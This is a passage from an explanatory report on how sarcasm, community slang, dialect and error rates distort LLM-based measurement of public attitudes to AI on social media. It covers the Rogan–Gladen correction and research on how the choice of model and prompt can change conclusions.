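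The other 500 posts were all sarcastic, and Haman chose them because GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind early ChatGPT, had mislabelled them. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick detected the sarcasm in all of them, and GPT-5 Mini did so in 99%. Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, detected it in 4%. Wass and colleagues also used GPT-3.5 Turbo to label posts about AI in health. Nobody knows how many of the posts it labelled positive were mock praise, but newer models would probably have caught more of it.

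Haman's posts are easier to classify than real ones because each contains its own clue, usually lavish praise next to feeble evidence, and because posts on which the three strongest models disagreed were excluded. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) instead tested models on Reddit posts and replies. Each question contained three replies, and the model had to classify all three correctly as sarcastic or not, which guessing would do 12.5% of the time. GPT-4o scored 38.5%, DeepSeek R1 28.5% and o3-mini 24%.

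If a model is equally likely to be right about each reply, those scores correspond to about 73%, 66% and 62% accuracy per reply, where guessing gives 50%. The five people whom Khodak and colleagues tested were right 82% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 92% of the time. Their task was easier, though, because they saw two replies and knew that exactly one was sarcastic. The commenters' own sarcasm markers are also an imperfect standard, so some of the models' apparent errors may be correct readings of unmarked sarcasm.

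The scores from Haman date from September 2025 and those from Kazemi and colleagues from early 2025. Much stronger models have come out since, and the best probably catch nearly all mock praise when the clue is in the post. They have less of an advantage when the clue is in the thread or the author's history. If the analyst supplies only the post, the only extra information a new model has is its greater knowledge of the world.

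### Recurring errors and what repairs them

The most obvious error is to take the words literally, which can produce findings that look meaningful. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful social media posts about US elections, reports that satire had the highest share of positive sentiment labels of any category, and suggests that this is because its tone is less hostile. Mock praise scored as praise would produce the same pattern. Stronger models avoid much of this error, and mentioning sarcasm in the prompt probably helps too. Haman's prompt did so by including "sarcastic critique" as a label. A prompt with only the labels "for", "against" and "neutral" lacks that hint.

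When a classifier lacks context, the fix is to supply it. *The Register Gap* cites work in which prompts that retrieved extra information improved sarcasm detection by up to 9.87% in macro-F1, the unweighted average of each label's F1 score. That work extended *Pragmatic Metacognitive Prompting Improves LLM Performance on Sarcasm Detection* (2024), which prompts the model to work through linguists' theories of how people convey more than they literally say.

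Replies are hard to label even with the whole thread. In *Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection*, Ding, He and colleagues (2025) labelled the stance of 17,063 samples from discussions on Weibo, a Chinese social media site. Their coders used the thread and each speaker's earlier comments in it, and reached a kappa of 0.83. The best model, which the team designed for the task, had the same information but scored a macro-F1 of 44% on targets that were not in its training data. The score covers stance in general, not just sarcasm, and the model was a modified BERT-type system, so a current LLM judge might do much better. Still, the gap between the coders and the model is a reason to distrust charts built from comments unless someone has tested the classifier on comments.

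Sarcasm can also depend on a picture. *ProCrit* (2026), a paper about sarcasm in posts that combine an image with text, lists analysing the text alone as a common mistake. A program that collects only text would count "Our new colleague is settling in nicely" as friendly to AI, even if the photo posted with it shows a delivery robot upside down in a canal.

A hashtag such as #sarcasm may not mean that a post is sarcastic. Oprea and Magdy examined an older collection of tweets whose makers had removed the tags #sarcasm and #sarcastic before showing the tweets to human coders. The coders labelled 486 (58%) of the 831 tweets that originally had a tag as not sarcastic. Some authors had probably used the tag to talk about sarcasm, as in "#sarcasm annoys me!". Others had probably added it because readers would otherwise have missed the joke, in which case the tag was right and the coders were wrong.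 Analysts should therefore leave hashtags in the text as evidence but not treat them as labels, and should not assume that a post without one is sincere.

Marker words are just as unreliable. When Khodak and colleagues trained a simple word-counting program on SARC, "obviously", "clearly" and "totally" were strong signs of sarcasm. But people also use these words when they are angry and sincere, as in "Obviously the companies don't care who loses their job."

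Classifiers can also make the opposite error and see sarcasm in plain posts. In *Sarc7*, Gao, Jeong and colleagues (2025) asked five models to sort 690 lines of television dialogue into seven types of sarcasm or "not sarcasm". One character, teasing a friend, mentions a lane full of liars "like you, you big liar!", and all the models labelled this playful line as obnoxious sarcasm. They also tried a prompt that told the model to compare the emotion of the line with that of the scene. This helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognise several types of sarcasm, but its accuracy on lines that weren't sarcastic fell to 66%, from 91% with an ordinary step-by-step prompt.

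The evidence on step-by-step prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, is mixed:

- According to *The Register Gap*, *SarcasmBench* (2024) found that it could make sarcasm detection worse, and that GPT-4 did worse than smaller models trained on labelled examples.
- Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Sarcasm Detection A Step-by-Step Reasoning Process in Large Language Models?*, reported a 3.5% improvement for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 from specialised prompts, one of which had the model trace contradictions in the text.
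- Gao and colleagues found that it raised accuracy for all five of their models, by between 5 and 16 points. For three of the five, however, macro-F1 fell, so some of the gain probably came from choosing the commonest labels more often.
- DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before they answer, did worse than GPT-4o on the Reddit replies.

Longer prompts also fix only some of these errors. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested whether definitions, examples and automatically tuned prompts could correct the errors nine models made with a bare prompt. Only 34.8% of the errors disappeared, and those the models had been most confident about were especially persistent. The main tests concerned toxic posts, with irony as a side check, so the exact figure may not apply to sarcasm about AI. Still, adding "watch out for sarcasm" to a prompt may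 not solve the problem.

Classifiers trained on labelled examples can do much worse on posts from a different source. Yi and colleagues trained BERT on each of six irony datasets and tested it on all six. It scored 0.78 when both the training and test posts came from the SemEval-2018 collection of tweets, but between 0.39 and 0.61 when either came from another dataset. A program that detects sarcasm well in one dataset may therefore do poorly on posts about AI, and its accuracy there is unknown until someone tests it.

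### When one side is more sarcastic

Errors from sarcasm and irony distort a chart most when they run in one direction. Suppose 500 posts are favourable to AI and 500 are hostile, so the true net score is 0. Among the hostile posts, 100 are sarcastic praise ("So glad a chatbot is marking my daughter's essays"). Among the favourable ones, 20 are mock alarm ("Help, the robot has summarised my meeting, we're all doomed"). A classifier gets every sincere post right but takes 70% of the other 120 literally.

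1. Of the 100 posts of sarcastic praise, 70 move to the favourable side.
2. Of the 20 posts of mock alarm, 14 move to the hostile side.
3. The classifier has made 84 errors in 1,000 posts, so it is 91.6% accurate.
4. It reports 500 + 70 − 14 = 556 favourable posts and 444 hostile ones, a net score of +11.2 points.

In general, the error in the net score is 2 × (share of sarcastic posts taken literally) × (sarcastic hostile posts − sarcastic favourable posts) / (all posts). The formula includes a 2 because each misread post leaves one side and joins the other. Here the error is 2 × 0.7 × 80/1,000 = 0.112. If both sides have the same number of sarcastic posts, the errors cancel, however many there are.

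| Sarcastic hostile posts | Sarcastic favourable posts | Share taken literally | Accuracy | Reported net score (true score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 70% | 91.6% | +11.2 |
| 60 | 60 | 70% | 91.6% | 0 |
| 20 | 100 | 70% | 91.6% | −11.2 |
| 100 | 20 | 48% | 94.2% | +7.7 |
| 100 | 20 | 1% | 99.9% | +0.2 |

In Haman's test, the average model missed 48% on the balanced half of the posts, while GPT-5 Mini missed 1% on the hard ones. If real sarcasm were as easy to detect as the sarcasm in Haman's test, choosing a good model would almost eliminate the problem.

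An ordinary validation would not reveal the problem in the first three rows. The classifier's kappa is 0.83, higher than the 0.786 between the two engineers in Koyama and colleagues' data-centre study. Recall for each label is more informative. In the first row, it is 97% for favourable posts and 86% for hostile ones.

The problem is even harder to see when human coders miss some of the same sarcasm. Suppose the coders take 40% of the sarcastic posts literally, and the classifier gets all of those wrong too. Then 48 of its 84 errors match the coders' labels, so its measured accuracy rises to 96.4%, and the coders' own net score is +6.4 instead of 0.

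Overcorrecting can be just as harmful. Suppose a classifier caught all 120 sarcastic posts but reversed the stance of 34% of the sincere ones, the rate at which Claude 3.5 Sonnet misjudged plain lines with the emotion prompt. It would be only 70% accurate and would give a net score of −5.4, because this example has more sincere posts on the favourable side.

### Is sarcasm about AI one-sided?

There seems to be no published count of how common sarcasm is on each side of the arguments about AI. The nearest evidence comes from Khodak and colleagues, who found that sarcasm was rarer in well-moderated and special-interest forums, such as the one for science, than in controversial and loosely moderated ones. If AI enthusiasts gather in specialist forums and critics in general ones, critics' posts would contain more sarcasm. The form of sarcasm may matter too, since mock praise is a standard way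 to complain about a product that doesn't work. Classifiers that miss sarcasm therefore seem more likely than not to make attitudes to AI products look too friendly.

Sarcasm could well bias results in the opposite direction for catastrophe. If the target claim is "AI could wipe out humanity", a sarcastic post would naturally be mock alarm from someone who finds the idea silly, such as "Oh no, the autocomplete is coming to kill us all." A classifier that took this literally would count a sceptic as a believer. The same classifier might overstate both fondness for chatbots and fear of extinction in the same set of posts.

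Researchers could use a modest amount of human coding to find out whether hostile posts are sarcastic more often than favourable ones. They would take a random sample of posts about one target, give coders the thread, any images and the poster's recent posts, and ask for both the stance and whether the post is sarcastic. They would sort the sample by the coders' stance labels, because the classifier would have labelled any mock praise it missed as favourable. If 20% of hostile posts and 4% of favourable ones were sarcastic, as in the example, a sample with 200 posts on each side would contain about 40 and 8 sarcastic posts, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Asking some posters what they meant, as Oprea and Magdy did, would show how often the coders had missed sarcasm.

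## What happens when words mean different things in different communities?

A classifier can also mislabel a sincere post if the words mean something different to its intended readers. "We're cooked," posted under news of a new AI model, may express despair in a forum for illustrators and delight in a forum for AI enthusiasts. Much of the slang in the AI debate varies in meaning this way, and some of it is newer than the models used to label it.

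### Insults, jokes and badges

Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2025) defines "clanker" as a derogatory word for a robot, a chatbot or anything else that uses AI. Star Wars characters have used it as an insult for robots since a 2005 video game, and in 2025 people began using it for chatbots. Michigan Public (2025) quotes an observer who remembered tweets from that January asking for "a slur for AI". By the summer, US senator Ruben Gallego was using the word to promote a bill on automated customer service.

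Not everyone who uses "clanker" is against AI. Fritinancy's *Word of the week* reports that users of r/prequelmemes, a subreddit for Star Wars jokes, argue over "clanker" and "clanka", a parody of the two forms of a racial slur. TechRadar's *Calling AI chatbots 'Clankers' is clunky and clueless* dismisses the word as an inside joke that marks people as members of an online subculture. A keyword count would treat the senator's post and a quarrel about spelling alike, although the post takes a position on a use of AI and the quarrel probably doesn't.

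"Slop" is an insult for what AI produces. Prospect's *Is it okay to say clanker?* (2025) applies it to fake, mass-generated images and text, which people who use chatbots every day can complain about too. On the social network Bluesky, the word has widened into a judgement on AI itself, according to Brooks and Dupuis's *AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)* (2025). Cambridge Dictionary also records "boomerslop", meaning slop that appeals to older Facebook users, and quotes a journalist who uses it affectionately. "Slopper" and "groksucker", both in Prospect, are insults for people who rely on chatbots.

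"P(doom)" is someone's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. Brooks and Dupuis use "High P(doom)ers" as a neutral label for one group of Twitter accounts. "Doomer" is more often an insult, though some people accept it. "e/acc", short for "effective accelerationism", is more often a label that supporters of faster AI development put in their own profiles, though their opponents use it as an accusation.

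The posts below are invented, and the readings are the likely ones.

| Invented post | In a forum of people worried about AI | In a forum of enthusiasts |
|---|---|---|
| "Finally, a doomer on the board." | welcomes the appointment | complains about it |
| "She's gone full e/acc." | criticism | congratulations |
| "New model's out. We're so cooked." | alarm | excitement |
| "My p(doom) is 10%." | fairly relaxed | surprisingly worried |

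When the same post would mean different things in two forums, a classifier that sees only the text has to give it the same label in both, so it will often be wrong in one of them.

### The same word in 474 forums

Lucy and Bamman (2021), in *Characterizing English Variation across Social Media Communities with BERT*, measured how often forums give common words their own meanings. They took 80,000 comments from each of 474 subreddits and used BERT to sort the uses of 13,240 words into senses by context. Then they scored how specific each sense was to a particular subreddit. For example, "python" means a spaceship in r/elitedangerous, and "nap" means the non-aggression principle in r/libertarian.

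One check of the method used glossaries that members of 57 subreddits had written for newcomers. About 31% of the glossary words that could be scored were in the top 2% of all words for community-specific meaning. The method still makes mistakes. In r/childfree, "spawn" means children, but the method gave it the sense that gamers use.

The forums with the most distinctive language were medium-sized, with loyal and active members. Forums devoted to AI risk probably fit that description better than r/news does, so the posts that matter most to a study of AI risk may be among the hardest for an outsider to read.

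The tone of a word can also vary between forums. *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora* (2016) calculated sentiment scores for the 5,000 most common words in each of 250 subreddits, using each subreddit's own comments. "Soft" was positive in r/TwoXChromosomes, a forum about women's perspectives, and negative in r/sports. "Insane" was negative in r/TwoXChromosomes but not in r/sports, so "the new model is insane" could be a complaint or a compliment.

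The women's forum agreed more closely on the tone of words with r/TheRedPill, a men's forum it trades abuse with (a correlation of 0.58), than with r/sports (0.41). If AI forums are similar, worried and enthusiastic ones may agree on the tone of most words, except the few they fight over. The worst misreadings could come from a forum with no stake in the argument, such as one for gamers.

### Words newer than the model

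A language model learns from text collected up to a cutoff date, but people keep inventing words after that. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) dated new Korean words and tested 21 models on words from before and after each model's cutoff. On average, the 13 commercial models correctly defined 34.7% of the earlier words and 11.1% of the later ones. Adding one sentence that used the word raised these figures to 51.7% and 31.2%.

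Those scores are strict, since a partly correct definition counted as wrong. When the models only had to choose which of four words fitted a blank, they were right 83.3% of the time even on words newer than their cutoff. That rough grasp of a word may often be enough for an LLM judge to label stance. Better models will know more of today's slang, but they should have the same trouble with words coined after their own cutoffs.

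Kim and colleagues left out old words with new senses, such as "slop" and "cooked", because it is hard to date a change of meaning. These words may mislead a model more than new words do, since it can confidently apply the old meaning. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *New Terms, New Toxicity*, studied harmless Chinese words that have become insults, such as "Android" for a person of low status. Of 490 insulting sentences, Google's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, detected 5.9%, GPT-4o 55.8% and the newer Gemini 3 Flash 91.8%.

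The team then trained a small model to search the web when a term seemed unclear. It caught 92.9% of harmful sentences, up from 62.1% before training. Judging by its accuracy, it wrongly flagged about 2 of 134 harmless sentences. A language model wrote the example sentences in the team's lexicon, so real posts may be harder to classify.

Older slang can also be ambiguous. Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, read 5,895 tweets containing "smack" and found that 28 were about opioids. GPT-5 identified 25 of the 28 and wrongly flagged 5 others. Searching for "cooked" to collect posts about AI would probably also return many irrelevant posts, such as recipes.

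To imitate slang that no model had seen, researchers replaced the drug terms in 80 opioid tweets, and the same terms in 80 unrelated tweets, with Pokémon names. Four LLMs had been at least 90% accurate on the original tweets. On the altered ones, 98% of the tweets they flagged were still about opioids, but they found only 59% of the opioid tweets, so nearly all their errors were misses. A classifier that hasn't kept up with slang will tend to miss relevant posts, which can make a measured trend fall when nobody's opinion has changed.

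Human coders can also fail to keep up with slang. One marked a tweet mentioning "actavis" as unrelated to drugs, while all four models marked it as related. The models were probably right, because Actavis made the codeine cough syrup used in a drink known as lean.

### What the classifier never sees

Pictures can also have community-specific meanings. *Social Meme-ing* (2023) grouped meme templates, the stock images to which people add captions, by meaning. In 94 of 784 groups (12%), subreddits differed significantly in the template they preferred. Even a model that can process images still needs information about how a particular forum uses them. On video sites, sound can change the meaning too. The caption "Meet my new coworker" expresses opposite stances when the soundtrack is a funeral march and when it is a love song.

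Slang is especially hard to interpret in short replies. A one-word reply of "clanker" could be aimed at a chatbot or at a person who writes like one, and it is impossible to tell which without the rest of the thread.

### Dialect

A model can label a message differently because of its dialect, even when it interprets every word correctly. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, wrote 20 messages in two versions with the same content, one in standard American English and one in African American Vernacular English. All 19 LLMs tested labeled the African American Vernacular English version angry more often, by 15 percentage points on average, and 18 labeled it toxic more often, by 9 points. The difference for anger was statistically significant in 9 of the models.

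A chart comparing anger about AI among Black and white Americans could therefore show a large gap between people who had said the same things. Törnberg argues that the usual check against a small human-coded sample is unlikely to catch this, and simple arithmetic supports his argument. If one post in 20 is in the dialect, a sample of 300 contains about 15 such posts, and a shift of 15 percentage points changes only about two of their labels. The experiment didn't test stance, which may be less sensitive to dialect than anger is.

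Older classifiers had the same problem. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes 2019 research in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Human coders in that research were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its likely dialect.

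Language models also do badly on other varieties of English. Song and colleagues cite a benchmark on which models are less accurate on varieties such as Indian English than on varieties such as British English, with the largest gap for sarcasm. *Far Out* (2026), a test on Australian and Indian slang, lists "amber fluid", meaning beer, among the models' outright failures.

A stronger model may not close the gap. Sabadin and colleagues tested whether five moderation systems could tell harmful messages from similar-looking harmless ones in eleven languages. The systems did worse than native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the difference between the best-served and worst-served languages grew.

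### Two studies of AI communities

LessWrong, a forum founded by the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, has a lot of its own jargon. One team used a program to sort 884 of its posts on AI risk by topic, and one of the resulting groups had the keywords "language, llm, llms, actor". The team expected these posts to discuss AI systems acting on their own, but after reading some, they found that "actor" mostly meant a human "bad actor" who misuses AI.

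Researchers distinguished abstract AI risks, such as a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) wiping out humanity, from tangible ones, such as criminals using a chatbot to write malware. They wrote 32 example sentences for each kind, and a program labelled every post by which set it resembled more. The share of posts labelled tangible rose from 28.5% in the year before ChatGPT's release to 39.5% in the year after.

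Three people agreed on a label for each of 40 posts, and the program matched 85% of those labels. With so few posts, the true figure could be anywhere from about 71% to 93%, and the test is too small to show whether the program was equally accurate before and after ChatGPT's release. This matters because one of the tangible examples is about jailbreaking ChatGPT, a name no post could have contained before ChatGPT existed. Part of the rise may come from the arrival of the word. The team left comments out of its closest reading because they were hard to interpret on their own. The labels also don't show whether a post's author believes in the risk it discusses.

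Brooks and Dupuis analysed far more material with less checking. Brooks started from about 50 hand-picked Twitter accounts, used follower data to find about 740 influential ones, and had an AI model summarise their views and sort them into five groups. He also had a model extract points of disagreement from 19 hand-picked essays on the future of AI. Dupuis studied Bluesky and Truth Social as stand-ins for the American left and right. GPT-5 extracted about 34,000 claims from 10,000 posts on each platform and labelled their sentiment towards AI.

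Dupuis wrote that 64% of Bluesky claims were "very negative", compared with 15% on Truth Social. A reader replied that the accompanying graph seemed to put 64% of Bluesky claims under "somewhat negative" and 15% under "very negative". Dupuis welcomed the correction and called the work exploratory, but stood by the finding that Bluesky had almost no posts in favour of AI. A manual search of the data had found hardly any.

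That search is the main check they describe. They report no human-coded sample, so nobody knows how often GPT-5 misread posts from either platform. Dupuis does warn that GPT-5 sometimes took a joke literally and cited the post as evidence for the opposite of what its author meant.

Even correct sentiment labels would have hidden an important difference between Bluesky and Truth Social. Bluesky is more hostile to AI, but Dupuis found that its users mostly ridicule worries about AI safety, while some Truth Social users take superintelligence seriously. "AI is going to kill us all" is therefore more likely to be a joke on Bluesky. An analyst who interpreted Bluesky's hostility as fear of extinction would conclude nearly the opposite of what Dupuis found.

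### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to recruit coders who belong to the community. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues did this in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) for three slurs that some Black, LGBTQIA+ and female users have reclaimed as terms of solidarity. Recruitment stayed open from October 2024 to April 2025, and 21 of the 54 people who signed up finished. Each of the 21 received a $45 gift card, for a total of $945 for labels on 300 posts.

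Low agreement between coders was a bigger problem than the money. Krippendorff's alpha among coders from the same community was between 0.06 and 0.21, little better than chance. Some of the disagreement comes from the study's design. The coders had no training, the posts often lacked context, and one question was whether they would report the post as hate speech, which is partly a matter of taste. Members of an AI forum would probably agree more about whether a post there is for or against regulation, but they would still need a codebook.

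If each community has its own codebook, totals from two forums are comparable only if "against" means the same thing in both. A reasonable compromise is to keep one set of label definitions and add a glossary for each forum. Much of a glossary may carry over between forums. *Semantic Variation in Online Communities of Practice* (2018) compared programming and football subreddits and found some meanings shared across a topic and others confined to one forum. The glossaries that Lucy and Bamman collected averaged 72 terms, and their method can suggest missing terms. Each entry should include a real post, since a single example helped so much in the Korean test. Someone also has to keep the glossaries up to date.

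Giving the LLM judge the thread takes more computing time. If it reads each comment together with the original post and the five comments before it, it processes roughly seven times as much text, and the data-centre study alone had over 100,000 comments. Web search adds further computing time. Adding an instruction to the prompt takes less. Carpenter and colleagues told their models that they were "particularly hip with online slang", a wording they kept after trying several on 100 tweets.

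The remaining remedy is to report error rates for each community. Sabadin and colleagues want the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups to be a main result, but they warn that small samples inflate it. Suppose a classifier is 80% accurate in each of five forums and is tested on 100 posts from each. The best and worst scores will differ by about 9 points on average by chance alone. With 1,000 posts from each forum, that gap shrinks to about 3 points, but people have to label 5,000 posts.

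## How do labelling errors change the reported level or trend?

Once researchers have measured a classifier's error rates, they can work out how far its total is likely to be from the true share of posts. That total contains the true cases the classifier found and the other posts it flagged by mistake:

measured share = recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Suppose a classifier flags posts that express worry about losing jobs to AI, with a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.10. If 20 of every 100 posts express this worry, it correctly flags 16 of them and wrongly flags 8 of the other 80, so the reported share is 24%. If the true share rises to 30%, it correctly flags 24 posts and wrongly flags 7, so the reported share is 31%. The reported share therefore rises by only 7 points when the true share rises by 10.

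Constant error rates shrink the reported trend because they multiply every change in the true share of posts by recall minus the false-positive rate, which is 0.70 here. They can bias the reported level in either direction. This classifier overstates how common a view is when fewer than a third of posts express it, and understates it when more do.

Error rates that change over time do more damage:

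| What happens | True share | Recall | False-positive rate | Chart shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 24% |
| Worry grows | 30% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 31% |
| New slang hides some worried posts | 20% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 20% |
| Worry grows, and new slang hides some of it | 30% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 25% |
| Jokes about robot colleagues catch on, and the classifier takes more of them literally | 20% | 0.80 | 0.15 | 28% |

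In the third row, the chart falls from 24% to 20% although nobody has changed their mind. The new figure happens to be exactly right, but anyone who compared it with the old one would report that worry was easing. In the fourth row, worry grows by half and the chart moves by one point. (A line can also move without any labelling errors, if different people start posting.)

### Rare views

False positives matter most when a view is rare, because the classifier could then wrongly flag almost every post. Suppose 8% of posts argue that AI could wipe out humanity, and the classifier has a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. Among 1,000 posts, it finds 64 of the 80 true cases and wrongly flags 46 of the other 920. The reported share is therefore 11%, and only 58% of the flagged posts are true cases. A researcher who used the flagged posts to summarise what "people worried about extinction"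 talk about would be including 46 posts that don't make this argument.

If only 1% of posts expressed the view, the chart would show nearly 6%, and six out of seven flagged posts would be mistakes. In the 8% example, raising recall from 0.80 to 0.90 lifts precision only from 58% to 61%, while halving the false-positive rate lifts it to 74%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which covers rule-breaking posts on platforms, gives the general reason: the relative error depends on the false-positive rate divided by the prevalence, so the false-positive rate dominates when the prevalence is small.

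### Working backwards from the chart

Solving the formula for prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which its two authors published in 1978 and which medical researchers use for screening tests:

prevalence = (measured share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

For a chart showing 24%, this gives (0.24 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 20%, the true share. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for LLM judges.

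The correction can change real results substantially. Pessianzadeh and colleagues reported that 26% of their Reddit posts expressed distrust of generative AI or its makers. Their test scores for that label imply a recall of 0.91 and a false-positive rate of about 12%. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimate to about 18%, plus or minus about 4 points. This may still be too high, because GPT-5.1 seems to have labelled nearly a fifth of the "neither" posts in the test as distrustful, compared with about 5% of the trusting ones, and "neither" posts were much more common in the full collection than in the test.

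The correction becomes unstable when recall is close to the false-positive rate. If recall is 0.30 and the false-positive rate is 0.20, the formula divides by 0.10, so a one-point error in the measured share becomes a ten-point error in the corrected share. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the margin of error can widen sharply in this situation. If the two rates are equal, the classifier flags cases and non-cases equally often, and its total contains no information about the true share.

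The corrected share can also be negative, which happens whenever the measured share is below the false-positive rate (*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability*, 2024). Analysts usually replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when correcting GPT-5.4's judgements of whether pairs of items from different peer reviews were similar. GPT-5.4 wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false-positive rate of 3.2%, but with so few pairs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. A measured share of 5% could therefore mean that nearly 5% of pairs were similar or that none were. Replacing negative estimates with zero also raises the average estimate. In the simulations of *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021), corrected estimates were too high when prevalence was 5% or less and the false-positive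 rate was 5% or more, mostly for this reason.

If a classifier flags no posts, there is no count to correct for labelling errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies LLM judges that check AI agents handling transactions, and argues that a reported rate of 0% from a judge with low recall can't put a limit on the true rate. Similarly, a dashboard may show almost no fear of a particular harm because its classifier can't recognise that fear.

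The formula's most serious weakness for a dashboard is that it assumes constant error rates. In the slang example, the measured share falls to 20% because recall has fallen to 0.60. An analyst who still believes that recall is 0.80 will calculate a corrected share of (0.20 − 0.10)/0.70 = 14%. The corrected line then falls by 6 points, from 20% to 14%, and the uncorrected line falls by 4, although the true share has not changed. Error rates can also depend on how many people see a post. If widely shared posts are harder to label, a correction based on ordinary posts will be wrong for any chart that weights posts by views.

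### Wrong conclusions from fairly accurate labels

Researchers often use labels to compare groups, and small differences in error rates can then look like differences of opinion. Suppose 20% of posts in each of two forums express worry about jobs. Recall is 0.80 in both, but the false-positive rate is 0.10 in one and 0.13 in the other. The classifier is about 87% accurate overall, but it reports 24.0% for the first forum and 26.4% for the second. This gap is not statistically significant at the 5% level with 2,000 posts from each forum, but it is with 5,000, so collecting more posts makes the false finding look more solid.

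Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often LLM labels lead to wrong conclusions. They use "LLM hacking" for any wrong conclusion that results from the choice of model, prompt or settings, intentional or not. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, including stance detection, sentiment and hate speech, and had 18 models produce 13 million labels, using five to seven prompts per task.

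The study tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One was that tweets mentioning "Trump" are more likely than others to treat content moderation as a problem. The study tested each hypothesis with human labels and with each set of LLM labels. A conclusion from the LLM labels counted as wrong if the difference was significant only with the LLM labels, significant only with the human labels, or significant with both but in opposite directions.

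| Labels from | False differences | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random choice | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The first column covers hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, and the next two cover the rest. The overall risk weights the two kinds of hypothesis equally, so it is half the sum of the first three columns. By this measure, the strongest models were wrong on about 31% of hypotheses and the smallest on about half.

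Random labels produced far fewer false differences than GPT-4o did. Random mistakes affect both groups equally, so they mostly hide real differences. A model's mistakes can also create differences, because they can follow a text's topic or vocabulary, which often differ between the groups. For the same reason, accuracy offered limited protection. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt scored an F1 of 0.93 and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Even when GPT-4o correctly identified a difference, its estimate of the size was off by 41% on average.

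Baumann and colleagues also tested whether someone could deliberately get a chosen result by picking the model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt made a difference appear significant. For 98.1% of the real differences, at least one combination hid the difference, and for 68.3% at least one reversed it. With 18 models and at least five prompts, each hypothesis had at least 90 combinations, so a high figure is not very surprising. But the rate was still 69.7% with only the seven best models, and a reviewer would probably accept any of those models without question.

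### Replies and newer results

The blog post *Language Model Hacking* accepts that results vary widely with the choice of model, but questions some of the paper's numbers. The paper treats human labels as the truth, although a strong model may sometimes be more reliable than the students or paid online workers who made them. About half of the hypotheses came from splitting texts by keyword, and the post argues that such splits almost never have exactly zero effect. Some differences that the paper counts as false may therefore be real, but there were too few human-labelled texts to detect them. The post favours using more random splits, where any difference must be due to chance.

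These objections weaken the 31% figure more than the 94.4% figure, because if 90 combinations give contradictory answers to the same question, someone can pick the answer they like, whichever one is true. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found a similar spread when it reanalysed an experiment on students' writing. The estimated benefit ranged from 0.11 to 0.22 depending on which of eight models marked the writing, and the paper did not determine which estimate was right.

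Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) report a more optimistic result in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took one concept from each of 14 political science studies and independently labelled 100 texts per study, and 13 LLMs applied the same codebooks. On the seven clearer tasks, the average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61 between the humans and 0.47 to 0.64 between the humans and each model except the oldest. On the other seven tasks, it was 0.28 between the humans and 0.29 to 0.44 between the humans and the models. Humans and models had difficulty with the same texts, and clarifying the codebook for one study raised agreement between the humans from 0.27 to 0.64.

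Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their human standard was low because nobody had trained for the tasks. Their results also concern individual labels, and a model can agree with people as often as people agree with each other but still err mostly in one direction on posts from a particular forum. The results do show that some apparent model errors are disagreements about unclear posts. Baumann and colleagues could not filter out these disagreements in the many tasks that had only one human label per text.

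Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range to show the uncertainty from ambiguous posts. Suppose 150 of 1,000 posts are ambiguous and 170 of the other 850 are worried. The share of worried posts is 17% if none of the ambiguous posts count as worried, and 32% if all of them do. To avoid reading every post, Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement between several LLMs as a sign of ambiguity, and check it against human judgement on a random sample.

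*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a safeguard against deliberate p-hacking. Researchers publish their prompt, settings and analysis in advance, then run them on the first suitable model released afterwards, so nobody could have tuned them to that model. The paper tests this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models had to identify which peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots, were written by AI. Prompts and settings that produced a false result on one model failed to do so on the next in 73.9% of cases on this task and 72.7% on the other.

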